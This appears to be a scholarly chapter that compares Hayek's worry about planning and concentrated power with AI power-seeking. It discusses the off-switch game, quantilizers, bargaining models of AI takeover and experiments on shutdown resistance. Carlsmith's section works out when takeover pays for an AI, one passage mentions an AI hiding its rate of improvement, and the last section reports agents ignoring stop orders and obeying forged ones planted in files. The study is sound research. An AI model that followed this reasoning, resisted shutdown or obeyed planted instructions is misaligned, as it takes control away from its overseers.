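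A more direct test uses state ownership, which was Hayek's main concern. In *You Have Nothing to Lose but Your Chains?*, Reinarts, Benzecry and Smith (2023) used expert ratings from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), going back to 1789, of how much of each country's capital the state owned or controlled. They found only one robust case of political freedom under heavy to complete state ownership, Belarus in 1991, and a few more when they included mixed economies with moderate to heavy state ownership. The published version, Benzecry, Reinarts and Smith (2024), reports only temporary exceptions, in countries such as Belarus and Ukraine during their transitions.

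Belarus and Ukraine are weak evidence about whether a planned democracy could last, because both were leaving the Soviet system and people gained freedom of speech before the state had time to sell its factories. Belarus later kept much of its industry state-owned and became a dictatorship under Alexander Lukashenko, as Hayek would have expected.

In a related study of universities, Benzecry, Reinarts and Smith (2025), in *Socialism*, examined 180 countries, many of them from 1900 onwards. No country under state socialism scored above 0.7 out of 1 for academic freedom in any year, but some scored above 3 out of 4 for the freedom to exchange and spread academic ideas, including Zambia from 1980 to 1990 and Bosnia and Herzegovina from 1992 to 1995. Bosnia was at war in those years, which is a reason not to put much weight on any single country's score.

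### What the correlations can tell us

In *Political and Economic Freedom, and the Social Orders*, Kapás and Czeglédi distinguish several versions of the hypothesis linking economic and political freedom. The strong version says that more economic freedom will bring more political freedom. China is an obvious problem for it. A more moderate version says that countries are unlikely to become democratic without economic freedom. Their own, weaker version applies only to countries where people outside the elite can freely start businesses and parties. In these countries, they argue, political freedom needs economic freedom to last. They find support for this in data on 130 countries from 1970 to 2005.

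The earlier studies they review disagree about whether economic freedom leads to political freedom or the reverse. Several used Granger tests, which check whether past changes in one thing help predict later changes in another. Farr and colleagues applied one to 78 countries from 1971 to 1995 and found that higher income led to more political freedom, while economic freedom did not. Thies found that political freedom led to economic freedom, with only weak evidence for the reverse. Dawson found effects in both directions. Pryor found a correlation between capitalism and political freedom across countries, but none in historical data going back to the nineteenth century.

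Even a clear result wouldn't settle the matter, because one thing can predict another without causing it. A government that expects to lose power might sell state companies to its friends before allowing elections. The sales would help predict the elections, but stopping the sales wouldn't keep the government in power.

The samples also contain fewer independent cases than their size suggests. East Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria each spent about forty years under communist rule, which gives about 240 annual observations of state ownership without political freedom. But the Soviet Union imposed both planning and dictatorship on these countries after its army had occupied them. Since they did not independently choose planning and then lose their democracies, the 240 observations are closer to one for testing whether planning leads to concentrated power.

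Hayek predicted the lack of long-lived planned democracies, but his opponents can explain it too. If voters can stop a plan, as Indian farmers and their allies stopped cooperative farming, democracies will rarely reach complete state ownership, and the lack of planned democracies would show that democratic checks work. Hayek could accept much of this, because he thought planners would have to choose between the plan and democracy. The dispute is about how often they would choose the plan, which we can't learn by counting countries that have already made the choice.

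Austria comes fairly close to a useful test case, a democracy that nationalised much of its economy for reasons unrelated to its politics. In 1946 its parliament nationalised the three largest banks and most heavy industry, largely to keep former German property out of Soviet hands. For decades Austria had one of the largest state sectors in Western Europe. The two main parties shared out jobs in the state firms among their supporters, much as one would expect when politicians control employment. But elections stayed free, and in 1970 the party that had led every government since 1945 lost power.

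## Whether the danger lies in holding ends fixed

British Labour and the Bolsheviks both had definite socialist goals, but only Labour left office when voters rejected it. This suggests that the danger lies in holding a goal fixed. But power-seeking might instead come from the goal being unlimited, from the planner being certain of it, or from maximising, which means always taking the action that ranks highest. These possible causes call for different remedies.

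An agent whose goal is open to correction still has a reason to gather resources. A ministry whose goal is to meet whatever target the cabinet sets may want control of the railways even more than a ministry devoted to steel, because trains will help it meet next year's target, whatever that is.

### Limited targets

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that giving the planner a target it can reach may not be enough to remove the danger. Suppose an AI has to make exactly one million paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely sure that it counted correctly. It may count again, build better sensors and guard the paperclips against theft, because each step makes success slightly more likely.

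The AI can have a reason to stop recounting if each recount has a downside. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the count is wrong, and each recount halves that chance. With no downside, the AI never has a reason to stop. If the downside of each recount equals a ten-thousandth of the value of success, the sixth is still worthwhile, since it adds about 0.00016 to the probability of success. The seventh adds only about 0.00008, so the AI stops after six.

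A cost has this effect only if it counts in the agent's ranking or lowers the chance of success. An electricity bill that somebody else pays does neither. Like the person who wants a stick of gum in Sharadin's example, an agent that is already likely to succeed gains too little from extra resources to justify much risk. But if people plan to switch it off halfway through the job, resisting them could greatly raise its chance of success, even though its goal is modest.

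Another option is satisficing, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. An AI that needs only a 95 per cent chance of success won't recount. But satisficing doesn't rule out extreme plans. Taking over the factory district also meets the threshold, and might be the first plan the AI finds. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) points out that a satisficer might even build a maximiser to do the job, since maximising is a very effective way to get a good enough result.

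### Staying close to what people would do

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a safer kind of satisficer. It starts with a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a person might take in its place, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q, which is the top 1 per cent when q = 0.01.

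Taylor proved that the expected harm from a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from the trusted distribution. When q is 1 per cent, the bound is 100 times, because choosing only from the top 1 per cent makes an action at most 100 times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. Suppose one official in a million, when asked how to raise steel output, would propose a plan that kills a million people. Following a random official's proposal would then cause one death on average. If the lethal plan ranks in the top 1 per cent, a quantilizer picks it one time in 10,000, causing 100 deaths on average. A maximiser would certainly pick it if it raised output the most.

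This bound covers harms the designers never thought of, provided the people they trust rarely cause them. Among all methods that never make an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is for those people, quantilizing achieves the highest expected utility. *when to use quantilization* compares it with pure imitation (q = 1), which keeps the guarantee but does no better than the people it copies, and with full optimisation, which has no guarantee.

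Hard tasks need a small q, though. If only one official in a billion would think of a good enough plan, q has to be about one in a billion, and the bound then allows a billion times the usual expected harm. A series of decisions causes a similar problem. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes a separate choice on each of five days, it can make a particular sequence of choices 100,000 (10⁵) times as likely. The tenfold bound still holds for harms that add up day by day, but not for harms that come from the combination of choices, as when a ministry gains a little control over each of five industries.

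The choice of trusted distribution therefore matters a great deal. A quantilizer that learned from Soviet grain collectors, for example, would confiscate grain. Turner and Tadepalli's results about keeping options open apply to quantilizers too, so random choice is not a safeguard in itself.

### Ruling actions out

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested a different kind of limit in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treated rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to other people in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of minimising rights violations. Suppose a government could stop a mob from killing five people by framing and executing one innocent person. A government that aimed only to minimise rights violations would carry out the execution, but a side constraint forbids it.

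A side constraint also differs from a heavy penalty. If a housing ministry subtracts ten houses from its score for every builder it conscripts, it will conscript any builder who adds eleven. Under a side constraint against conscription, it will conscript no one, however many houses that would add. The ministry could then hold its target fixed, feel certain of it and maximise it while leaving every builder free to quit.

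But a maximiser has a reason to look for gaps in its constraints. The ministry might buy up the homes near its building sites and rent them only to people who stay in the trade. Risk is another difficulty. A rule against causing any death would stop almost all building if it covered every small risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which means weighing harms against benefits again. Nozick himself left open whether side constraints apply when respecting them would lead to catastrophe. A planner who thinks the future of humanity depends on the plan will keep finding cases where that exception seems to apply.

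### The value of asking first

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) focuses on certainty. It models a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility but doesn't know how much she would value the action it is considering. The robot can act without giving her a chance to stop it, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and let her approve it or switch the robot off.

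Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the person overseeing the robot knows the action's true value, she will approve it when it's good and stop it when it's bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working, even though nobody gave it the goal of obeying her.

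The human's choice of whether to switch the robot off is useful to the robot because it depends on what the robot's action is worth. If lightning switched the robot off, the robot would learn nothing about the action's worth. A minister who isn't sure whether people want steel or houses has a similar reason to let them vote. Popper wanted reformers to treat complaints as evidence because the reformers could be wrong.

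If the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, it gains nothing by deferring, and any chance of human error makes deferring worse than acting. Human error also reduces the gain for an uncertain robot, and the more confident the robot is, the less error it takes to eliminate the gain. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the action is worth. Deferring in the original example is then worth 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e, which falls to 0 when e is 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

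| Probability that the action is good | Best result without asking | Deferring to a human who never errs | Error rate at which the gain vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot should sometimes ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. They show that when the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve, its incentive to defer is the variance of its belief multiplied by how strongly the person's approval responds to the action's value, minus a second term. That term is the size of the action's expected value multiplied by the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess.

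Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because it then can't choose useful actions to propose. "The Off-Switch Game" finds that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that excess uncertainty does more damage when the robot has more actions to choose from. The paper also acknowledges that, in its model, the robot can learn what the person wants only from her. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

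Later papers relax some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to other beliefs and other kinds of human irrationality. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing an imperfectly rational human will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences, and even that uncertainty isn't always enough.

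*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises two objections. The first is that an AI might not value learning what people want. The original result assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid free information because it could be misleading. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, and an agent that isn't certain it will update correctly can sometimes do better by refusing to learn.

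The other objection is that people send misleading signals. Neth imagines an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. If the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2 per cent, Rob books without asking. At 2 per cent, he might still listen to her but would book the hotel whatever she said.

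Neth thinks this brings back the problem the game was meant to solve. The game was supposed to spare designers from specifying exactly what people value, but now they have to give the robot the right initial beliefs about what people value. Neth seems right if the aim is a guarantee, although the game still gives some reason for optimism about high-stakes choices. If the bad result in the table's third row were worth −2,000 instead of −20, acting without asking would have a negative expected value, and deferring would beat switching off as long as the person erred less than about a third of the time. But the robot has to know how bad the bad result would be. Neth worries about a robot that doesn't check with people because it is confident in a climate plan that would permanently turn the sky orange.

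Thornley (2024) proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when this means giving up something else they value. In other work, he suggests dropping the assumption that an agent can compare every pair of outcomes. For example, an agent might prefer more sales to fewer within a working life of any given length, but have no preference between working for one day and working for two. It would then have no reason to sacrifice sales to postpone its shutdown. This agent would be safe because its ranking is incomplete, like that of Raz's planner, who doesn't rank nursing against music.

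### Practices and virtues instead of goals

All of these designs keep some ranking of outcomes. In The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, Peli Grietzer argues that rational people don't have goals in this sense, and that rational AI systems shouldn't either. People take part in practices such as mathematics, friendship and crafts, which have their own standards for judging actions. A mathematician cares about the future of her field, but she tries to improve it by doing good mathematics, which Grietzer sums up as "promote x x-ingly". Good work tends to lead to more good work, so she seldom has to choose between doing mathematics well and promoting it.

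A practice limits the means a person uses. A scientist who cared only about spreading what she believed was true might turn to fraud, bribery or slander. A scientist who promotes science scientifically submits her results for others to judge, so they can correct her idea of where the field should go.

Grietzer extends this to general virtues such as kindness and proposes a rule for choosing actions. The agent scores each action for its own kindness, then adds a smaller, capped amount for the kindness it expects from its later actions. Suppose present kindness earns up to 10 points and future kindness up to 3. An action that scores 7 for the present and 3 for the future beats one that scores 9 and 0, but an action that scores 2 for the present can total at most 5, however much kindness it leads to. Without the cap, enough expected future kindness could justify any cruelty. The rule works best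 when kind actions are also fairly effective ways to bring about more kindness, and Grietzer thinks they usually are.

He makes a similar argument about corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it. An AI that tried to maximise its lifetime corrigibility might seize power to stop anyone making it less corrigible, whereas one that treated corrigibility as a practice would try to stay corrigible, but only by corrigible means.

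It is hard to say where a practice ends. An AI mathematician may open a programming tool as part of its work, which raises the question of whether it might also take over the Earth for computing power. Grietzer thinks mathematics probably has natural boundaries that exclude this, but admits the matter isn't simple. Every practice needs outside support, and an AI that supports one could harm everyone else. His example is a marriage therapist AI that looks after a couple on Mars and strips the Earth for computing power to do its job better. He expects general virtues such as kindness and honesty to prevent this, so in the most dangerous cases he relies more on these virtues than on the practice.

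Other writers propose training AI in ordinary virtues such as integrity, kindness and dutifulness from the start. They argue that people who disagree about the ideal society can still agree on what makes someone trustworthy, and so would have less reason to fight over whose values the AI gets. Small training errors might also do less harm. An AI that maximises something slightly different from human flourishing could take over the world to get it, while an AI with a slightly mistaken idea of how to be a loyal friend may only behave a little oddly.

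Critics reply that people agree more on the words for virtues than on how to apply them. Kindness could cover animals and other AI systems, and an agent can be dutiful to a terrible leader. An AI might decide that its opponents have behaved dishonourably and that attacking them is therefore just. Some add that developers who could reliably train an AI to have the right virtues could probably train it to have the right goals too.

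A virtuous AI still has to plan. To organise a friend's birthday party, it has to predict the results of different actions and choose the ones that work. The inner planner that does this is unlikely to need much power for a party, but people may want help with harder tasks, such as preventing other AI systems from seizing control. The most effective plan could then be to seize control first. Defenders of virtuous AI can say that the virtue limits which plans the AI considers. The virtue then acts as a side constraint, and the designers still need to make sure the inner planner doesn't find a way around it.

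### Why some expect ruthlessness anyway

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, the AI researcher Byrnes (2026) expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be ruthless unless researchers make a breakthrough. An AI couldn't build innovative companies or create new sciences by choosing actions at random, and he thinks it has only two practical ways to find the right actions. It can imitate skilled people, or it can have goals and search for actions that achieve them, as planning systems and reinforcement learning do.

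Byrnes argues that search tends to turn harmless-sounding objectives into ruthless ones. An AI that wants a person to be happy may decide to drug them. One that learns it is bad to lie may conclude that it is bad to get caught lying. He thinks language models usually aren't like this, because they get nearly all their abilities from imitating people, most of whom aren't ruthless.

Byrnes doesn't think imitation can lead to superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented language, science and industry without outside help. To match that, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks they would have to select ideas by their results. Over time, they would depend more on this selection and less on the original human examples.

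A commenter on the post objects that people also learn from results, but their social instincts stop most of them from being ruthless. The commenter suggests that an AI that imitated people well enough might pick up those instincts along with the ability to invent. Byrnes replies that language models are good at copying what a person knows at a given time, but not how that person learns and changes. He agrees that social instincts restrain people and hopes programmers can give AI something similar, but he thinks nobody yet knows how.

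Byrnes's sharp division between imitation and search is the part of his argument most open to doubt. Developers already combine the two, and the same commenter notes that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training. Byrnes would expect that to make the systems more ruthless, while a more optimistic researcher would expect them to keep their human habits. The argument also depends on the search covering actions that affect people. Byrnes is happy to let a ruthless AI play chess. A chess program has a fixed goal and never evaluates that goal, but it can choose only legal moves. An AI that runs a company can choose from a huge range of actions that affect people, and nobody can list in advance all the ones it should avoid.

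## When taking control pays better than bargaining

Even a ruthless AI running a company would have to decide whether taking control was worth the risk, because it might do well within the rules and the attempt might fail. Governments, parties and armies face the same choice. Tarsney finds that having near-absolute power would suit almost any goal, but a planner has to compare an uncertain attempt to gain that power with what it can get by agreement.

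### A sure share or a gamble

Suppose a planner can get half of a prize worth 1 by agreement, or try to seize all of it. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.6, the struggle destroys a tenth of the prize, and failure leaves the planner with nothing.

If the planner's utility is linear in its share of the prize, each extra bit is worth as much to it as the last. The attempt then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, against 0.5 for the deal, so the planner tries to seize control. If its utility is the square root of its share, each extra bit is worth less than the one before. The deal is then worth about 0.71 and the attempt about 0.6 × √0.9 = 0.57, so the planner takes the deal. The table also includes a planner with increasing returns, whose utility is the square of its share.

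| Returns to a larger share | Half for certain | Attempt to seize all | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing (square root) | 0.71 | 0.57 | 75% |
| Constant (linear) | 0.50 | 0.54 | 56% |
| Increasing (square) | 0.25 | 0.49 | 31% |

Most people have diminishing returns to money, since a second house is worth less to them than a first. A planner that wants as much steel as possible has constant returns. A movement that thinks a half-transformed society is hardly better than an untransformed one has increasing returns. All three can have equally fixed preferences, so the temptation to seize control in these cases depends on how much the planner loses by settling for part of what it wants.

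The choice also depends on the size of the offer. With a 0.6 chance of success, even the square-root planner uses force if its share falls below about 0.32. A rival that keeps cutting a cautious planner's share can therefore provoke an attack.

### Why a costly fight leaves room for a deal

The linear planner chooses to fight because half is too low an offer, but peace is still possible. If the other side also has linear utility, its 0.4 chance of winning is worth 0.36. Both sides would therefore prefer any agreement that gives the planner between 0.54 and 0.64 to fighting. That range is 0.1 wide because fighting would destroy 0.1 of the prize.

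The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, proved a general version of this. In his example, two parties have to divide $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Aversion to risk widens the range of such splits, and if both parties dislike risk, a deal exists even when fighting costs nothing. An explanation of a war therefore has to show what kept the two sides from a deal that would have been better for both, as well as why each thought the war would do it more good than harm.

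Private information can prevent a deal. If each side in the $100 example thinks it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, each wants at least $55 and no split will satisfy both. Rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, one side must know something the other doesn't. They could tell each other what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, and to hide its battle plans because revealing them would make them less likely to work. A weak state may even fight a war it expects to lose so that others will think it hard to subdue. Fearon gives Finland's war against the Soviet Union as an example.

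Another obstacle to bargaining is a prize that can't be divided, such as a throne. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, since one side can usually compensate the other with money or a concession elsewhere. The sides can also draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. He thinks that when states treat something as indivisible, the reason is usually domestic politics. An AI's owners could likewise make shutdown less all-or-nothing by offering to run the AI again later or to devote some computing power to its goal. But if a planner considers any compromise worthless, its own preferences make the prize indivisible.

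Fearon's remaining obstacle is that the parties may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. He imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shootout. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff. Repeated dealings don't help, because the one who is killed can't retaliate.

A large advantage from striking first also leaves states with no deal that both prefer to attacking. Suppose each state has a 65 per cent chance of winning if it attacks first and a 35 per cent chance if the other does, and each loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. Each then needs at least 0.55 of the prize to make waiting worthwhile, and those shares add up to more than the whole. Fearon thinks an advantage this large is rare. European leaders greatly overrated the first strike in July 1914, but even they didn't reason that some state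 would always want to attack. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes the other obstacles to agreement worse.

### When one side is losing ground

Fearon considers a shift in power a more common cause of war. Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. A war this year would decide who gets both, and any war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The stronger side would win a war this year with probability 0.7, so its expected payoff from fighting is 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.

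If the declining side waits, its chance of winning a war next year falls to 0.1. Its rival could then expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from fighting over next year's prize, so the rival would never concede more than 0.2. Even if the rival gives up all of this year's prize, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 to the declining side, so the declining side attacks.

Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the declining side 0.7 each year. It would get 1.4 in total and its rival 0.6, whereas the rival expects only 0.5 from a war now. But next year the rival would keep just 0.3 under this deal and could get 0.8 by fighting, so nobody can rely on its promise to keep the deal. The declining side attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later. It does so even if it doesn't fear an invasion, isn't mistaken about anything and is no greedier than its rival.

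Peace becomes possible again if the declining side's later chance of winning is at least 0.2, or if war inflicts losses of at least 0.15 on each side. The rising side may also give up some of its new strength to avoid an attack, which is how Fearon interprets the old European practice of compensating rivals for territorial gains.

The same reasoning applies to a governing party that expects to lose the next election. If the winners would jail its leaders and never hold another vote, the party has a strong reason to cancel the election while it still controls the army. If it can expect to return to office, it loses much less by accepting defeat. Durbin insists that parties must trust one another not to persecute the losers, and such trust would reduce this danger. A coup is also less likely to succeed if soldiers might refuse orders, and AI systems that could replace those soldiers would remove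 that obstacle.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) expects failures of information and commitment to be especially likely between people and AI systems with broadly human abilities. An AI's abilities are hard to measure and might grow suddenly, and its workings are hard to interpret. He suggests measuring AI abilities better, capping their growth, making AI systems more like humans, and letting these systems take part in democratic institutions.

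In Fearon's model, people would be the declining side if AI kept improving, so they would have a reason to strike first. An AI that expected this would have a reason to act early or to hide how fast it was improving. A cap on capabilities would slow the shift in power, while better measurement would only help with the lack of information. States may face similar pressure from one another. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence.

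### What an AI would have to weigh

Carlsmith has since set out conditions under which an AI would rationally try to take over. It has to be able to make plans, stick to them, and consider takeover as one of them. It also has to care about results in the world over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and be useful.

If an AI meets these conditions, the choice depends on five things:

- how satisfied it would be with its best peaceful option
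- how much it would value the world after a successful takeover
- how much it objects to what it would have to do along the way
- how likely it is to succeed
- how bad a failed attempt would be for it

For the linear planner, let P be the value of its best peaceful option, S the value of successfully taking control (after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the means) and F the value of trying and failing. If S is the largest of the three, trying to take control has a higher expected value than the peaceful option when the chance of success is above (P − F)/(S − F).

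| Situation | P | S | F | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the prize on offer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 56% |
| Failure is much worse than getting nothing | 0.5 | 0.9 | −1 | 79% |
| It strongly dislikes the means | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 83% |
| It has to share the prize with two allies | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | Never pays |
| It expects its owner to replace it soon | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0 | 6% |

Carlsmith points out that the classic argument for expecting AI takeover assumes an AI so powerful that it could take over very easily and in many different ways. The chance of failure then hardly matters, and the AI's scruples hardly matter either, because it can look for a route that doesn't violate them.

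For a weaker AI, the risk of failure, the methods required and the damage done by a takeover all matter a good deal. Even a 1 per cent risk of losing its paperclips would usually be enough to stop Bostrom's paperclip AI from seizing power just to check its count. If only a few routes to power exist, and all of them require hacking or lying, fairly crude training against hacking and lying might be enough to prevent a takeover. The value of success also depends on what would be left, since someone who would accept rule over a peaceful kingdom may not want to rule it after a nuclear war.

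None of this makes the strongest systems safe, and Carlsmith accepts that they may be the ones we ultimately have to worry about. He thinks weaker systems could help people prepare for them, for example by improving cybersecurity and AI safety research. Whether the weaker systems would help reliably depends partly on what they would gain by cooperating.

An AI might also gain wealth and influence lawfully, by selling its services. That would avoid a war with people and with other AI systems that have different goals. If AI systems did this on a large enough scale, they could end up owning nearly everything, which would support the concentration claim but not the domination claim. However, an AI can choose this route only if it is allowed to keep what it earns.

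### Whether rights could make peace pay

Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. It can't own anything, and its owner can delete or retrain it at will. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that this could trap people and moderately powerful AI systems with different goals in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither attacked. Attacking here includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

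Threatening the AI with punishment adds little, because it already expects to be shut down. A right not to be deleted might seem better. In one version of the model, people still make the AI work for them, but the law guarantees it a payoff of 1,500 and leaves people with 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to the 1,000 it would get if both sides fought, and people prefer their 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

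The result is fragile, however. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people have only 3,999 to share with an obedient AI. They would have to give it more than 1,000 to stop it rebelling, leaving them less than 3,000, so no transfer works. People also give up some of their payoff by honouring the right, so the AI may expect them to withdraw it later.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, much as companies can. A court could then enforce an AI's agreement to design a vaccine in return for computing power. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since an attack might leave no court to enforce it. In their model, each enforceable trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

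The power-shift example shows why trade can help. Suppose peaceful trade gives each side an extra 0.05 a year. The declining side can now get up to 1.05 this year. Next year its rival would also lose trade by fighting, so the rival would concede up to 0.25 of the prize, and the declining side would get another 0.05 from trade. Peace is therefore worth up to 1.35 to the declining side, more than the 1.3 it expects from war. But if the rival will have no use for trade next year and will end it, peace is worth at most 1.25 and the declining side attacks. The proposal therefore depends on trade continuing to matter after AI systems have become stronger.

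Salib and Goldstein think trade with humans could matter for a long time because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI earns $1,000 an hour designing drugs and could inspect a building in six minutes. The inspection would cost it $100 of drug work, so it gains by paying a person $50 to do it instead, even if the person takes all day. But the person also occupies land and uses energy. A powerful AI might value that land and energy more than the inspections, and then trade alone wouldn't protect the person.

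The count of 1,667 trades has a similar problem. The model gives a successful attacker 5,000 and then stops, but a real winner could keep producing with what it had taken. If it earned 1 in each later round, trade would need more than 2,500 rounds to overtake the attack, and if it earned 3, trade would never catch up. Impatience also favours attacking. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less to an agent than the one before, all its future trades together are worth at most 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from a successful attack.

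Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side needs some trust in the other, because a side that stays peaceful while the other attacks gets nothing. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 and the other payoffs stay the same, an AI should trade only if it thinks people are more likely than not to remain peaceful. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Contract rights therefore reduce the trust that peace requires, but they don't remove Fearon's commitment problem.

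AI systems might also use their earnings to gather power. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI with property has something to lose, so the law can deter it with fines and other penalties. That seems reasonable for an AI the courts can still control. Salib and Goldstein accept that their results depend on the payoffs, and that an AI strong enough to reliably overpower humanity may not need anything from people.

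### How far AI systems resemble nation-states

Rory Svarc argued in the journal *Philosophy of AI* that AI systems could have goals that conflict with ours without destroying us. Countries often want incompatible things, yet most survive. A state can seek power and still care somewhat about people in other countries.

In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sympathise with the general point but see two differences. States deter one another because each can do the other serious damage, but people may be unable to deter an AI vastly more powerful than they are. They are also considering what could happen over thousands of years, in which time rivalry between states might itself cause a catastrophe that threatens human survival. A constant risk of only 0.1 per cent a year would add up to about 63 per cent over a thousand years.

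The point about deterrence is the stronger of the two. The comparison with states works fairly well for AI systems that would run a real risk by attacking, which are also the ones Salib and Goldstein's proposal covers. It works less well for an AI that could win easily, because the strength of their rivals is what usually restrains Mearsheimer's great powers. The reply about long periods shows that peace between states may not last, but it gives no reason to think that peace with AI systems would be less stable.

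Cappelen and colleagues add that an AI's desire for power or survival is more likely to lead to catastrophe if people constantly replace AI systems, take the proceeds of their work and frustrate their goals. This situation corresponds to the last row of the table above, where an AI with little to lose attacks at a 6 per cent chance of success.

Having several powerful AI systems might restore some of the balance that exists among states. Suppose each superintelligent AI has an even chance of sharing human values. If there is only one, people have an even chance of getting everything or nothing. If there are many and they bargain, the half that share our values might secure about half the resources for us. If our utility is the square root of our share of the resources, a guaranteed half gives us a utility of 0.71, while the gamble on a single AI has an expected utility of 0.5.

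Cappelen and colleagues warn that this simple model may be too hopeful. The AI systems might fight instead of bargaining, and those that share our values might be weaker because making them safe has reduced their abilities. It might also be easy for a hostile AI to destroy humanity even if friendly ones tried to protect us.

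## What AI agents have done in experiments and incidents

The arguments so far concern agents that would consider trying to gain power. AI agents now do real work, so researchers can observe what they do when more access would help them finish a task, or when someone orders them to stop partway through.

Suppose the agent clearing a backlog of customer complaints is told to stop but carries on. If it carried on because a shutdown would have left the backlog uncleared, it resisted shutdown as a means to its goal, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. But there are several more ordinary explanations. It may have been instructed to finish the job whatever happened. Training may have rewarded finished jobs so often that the agent continues out of habit. It may be copying how AI systems behave in the stories it learned from. It may also have misread the order or thought it was forged.

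Researchers can separate these explanations to some extent by changing one thing at a time. If the agent stops once its instructions say that stop orders come first, the earlier instructions probably caused its failure to stop. If it takes extra access only when the job needs it, the access was probably a means to the job. The reasoning a model writes before acting also helps, although the reasons it gives may have had little effect on what it did.

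An agent rewarded for high test scores may learn to pursue them as a goal, and it may then break into a computer to get them. It would then be seeking power as a means to a goal that nobody intended it to have.

### Orders to stop

In *ShutdownMod*, the newest set of shutdown tests, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a stop order partway through recordings of programming agents at work and asked a model to continue from there. The order had six wordings, including ones that cited a cancelled task, an emergency elsewhere in the company or the agent's nearly exhausted budget. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from its authorised operator. There were 63,000 tests, covering seven models, 150 tasks or recordings, ten stopping points for each and the six wordings.

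The models postponed, refused or ignored the order in 0.8 per cent of tests on a collection of software bugs, 1.4 per cent on recordings of developers' real work, and 3.6 per cent on command-line tasks. A few models accounted for most of these cases. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.7 per cent of the command-line tests. Four of the seven models did so in at most 1.1 per cent of tests on both the bugs and the command-line tasks.

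The signature check made a large difference. In similar command-line tests without it, Qwen's rate was 47.5 per cent, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 was 23 per cent instead of zero. Biyani and colleagues also planted 32 forged stop orders in files that the agents read. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which seldom ignored a real order, obeyed 26 of the forged ones. Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none. A model that ignores an unsigned order may be guarding against forgeries, so a test that gives it no way to check the sender will count some of that caution as resistance.

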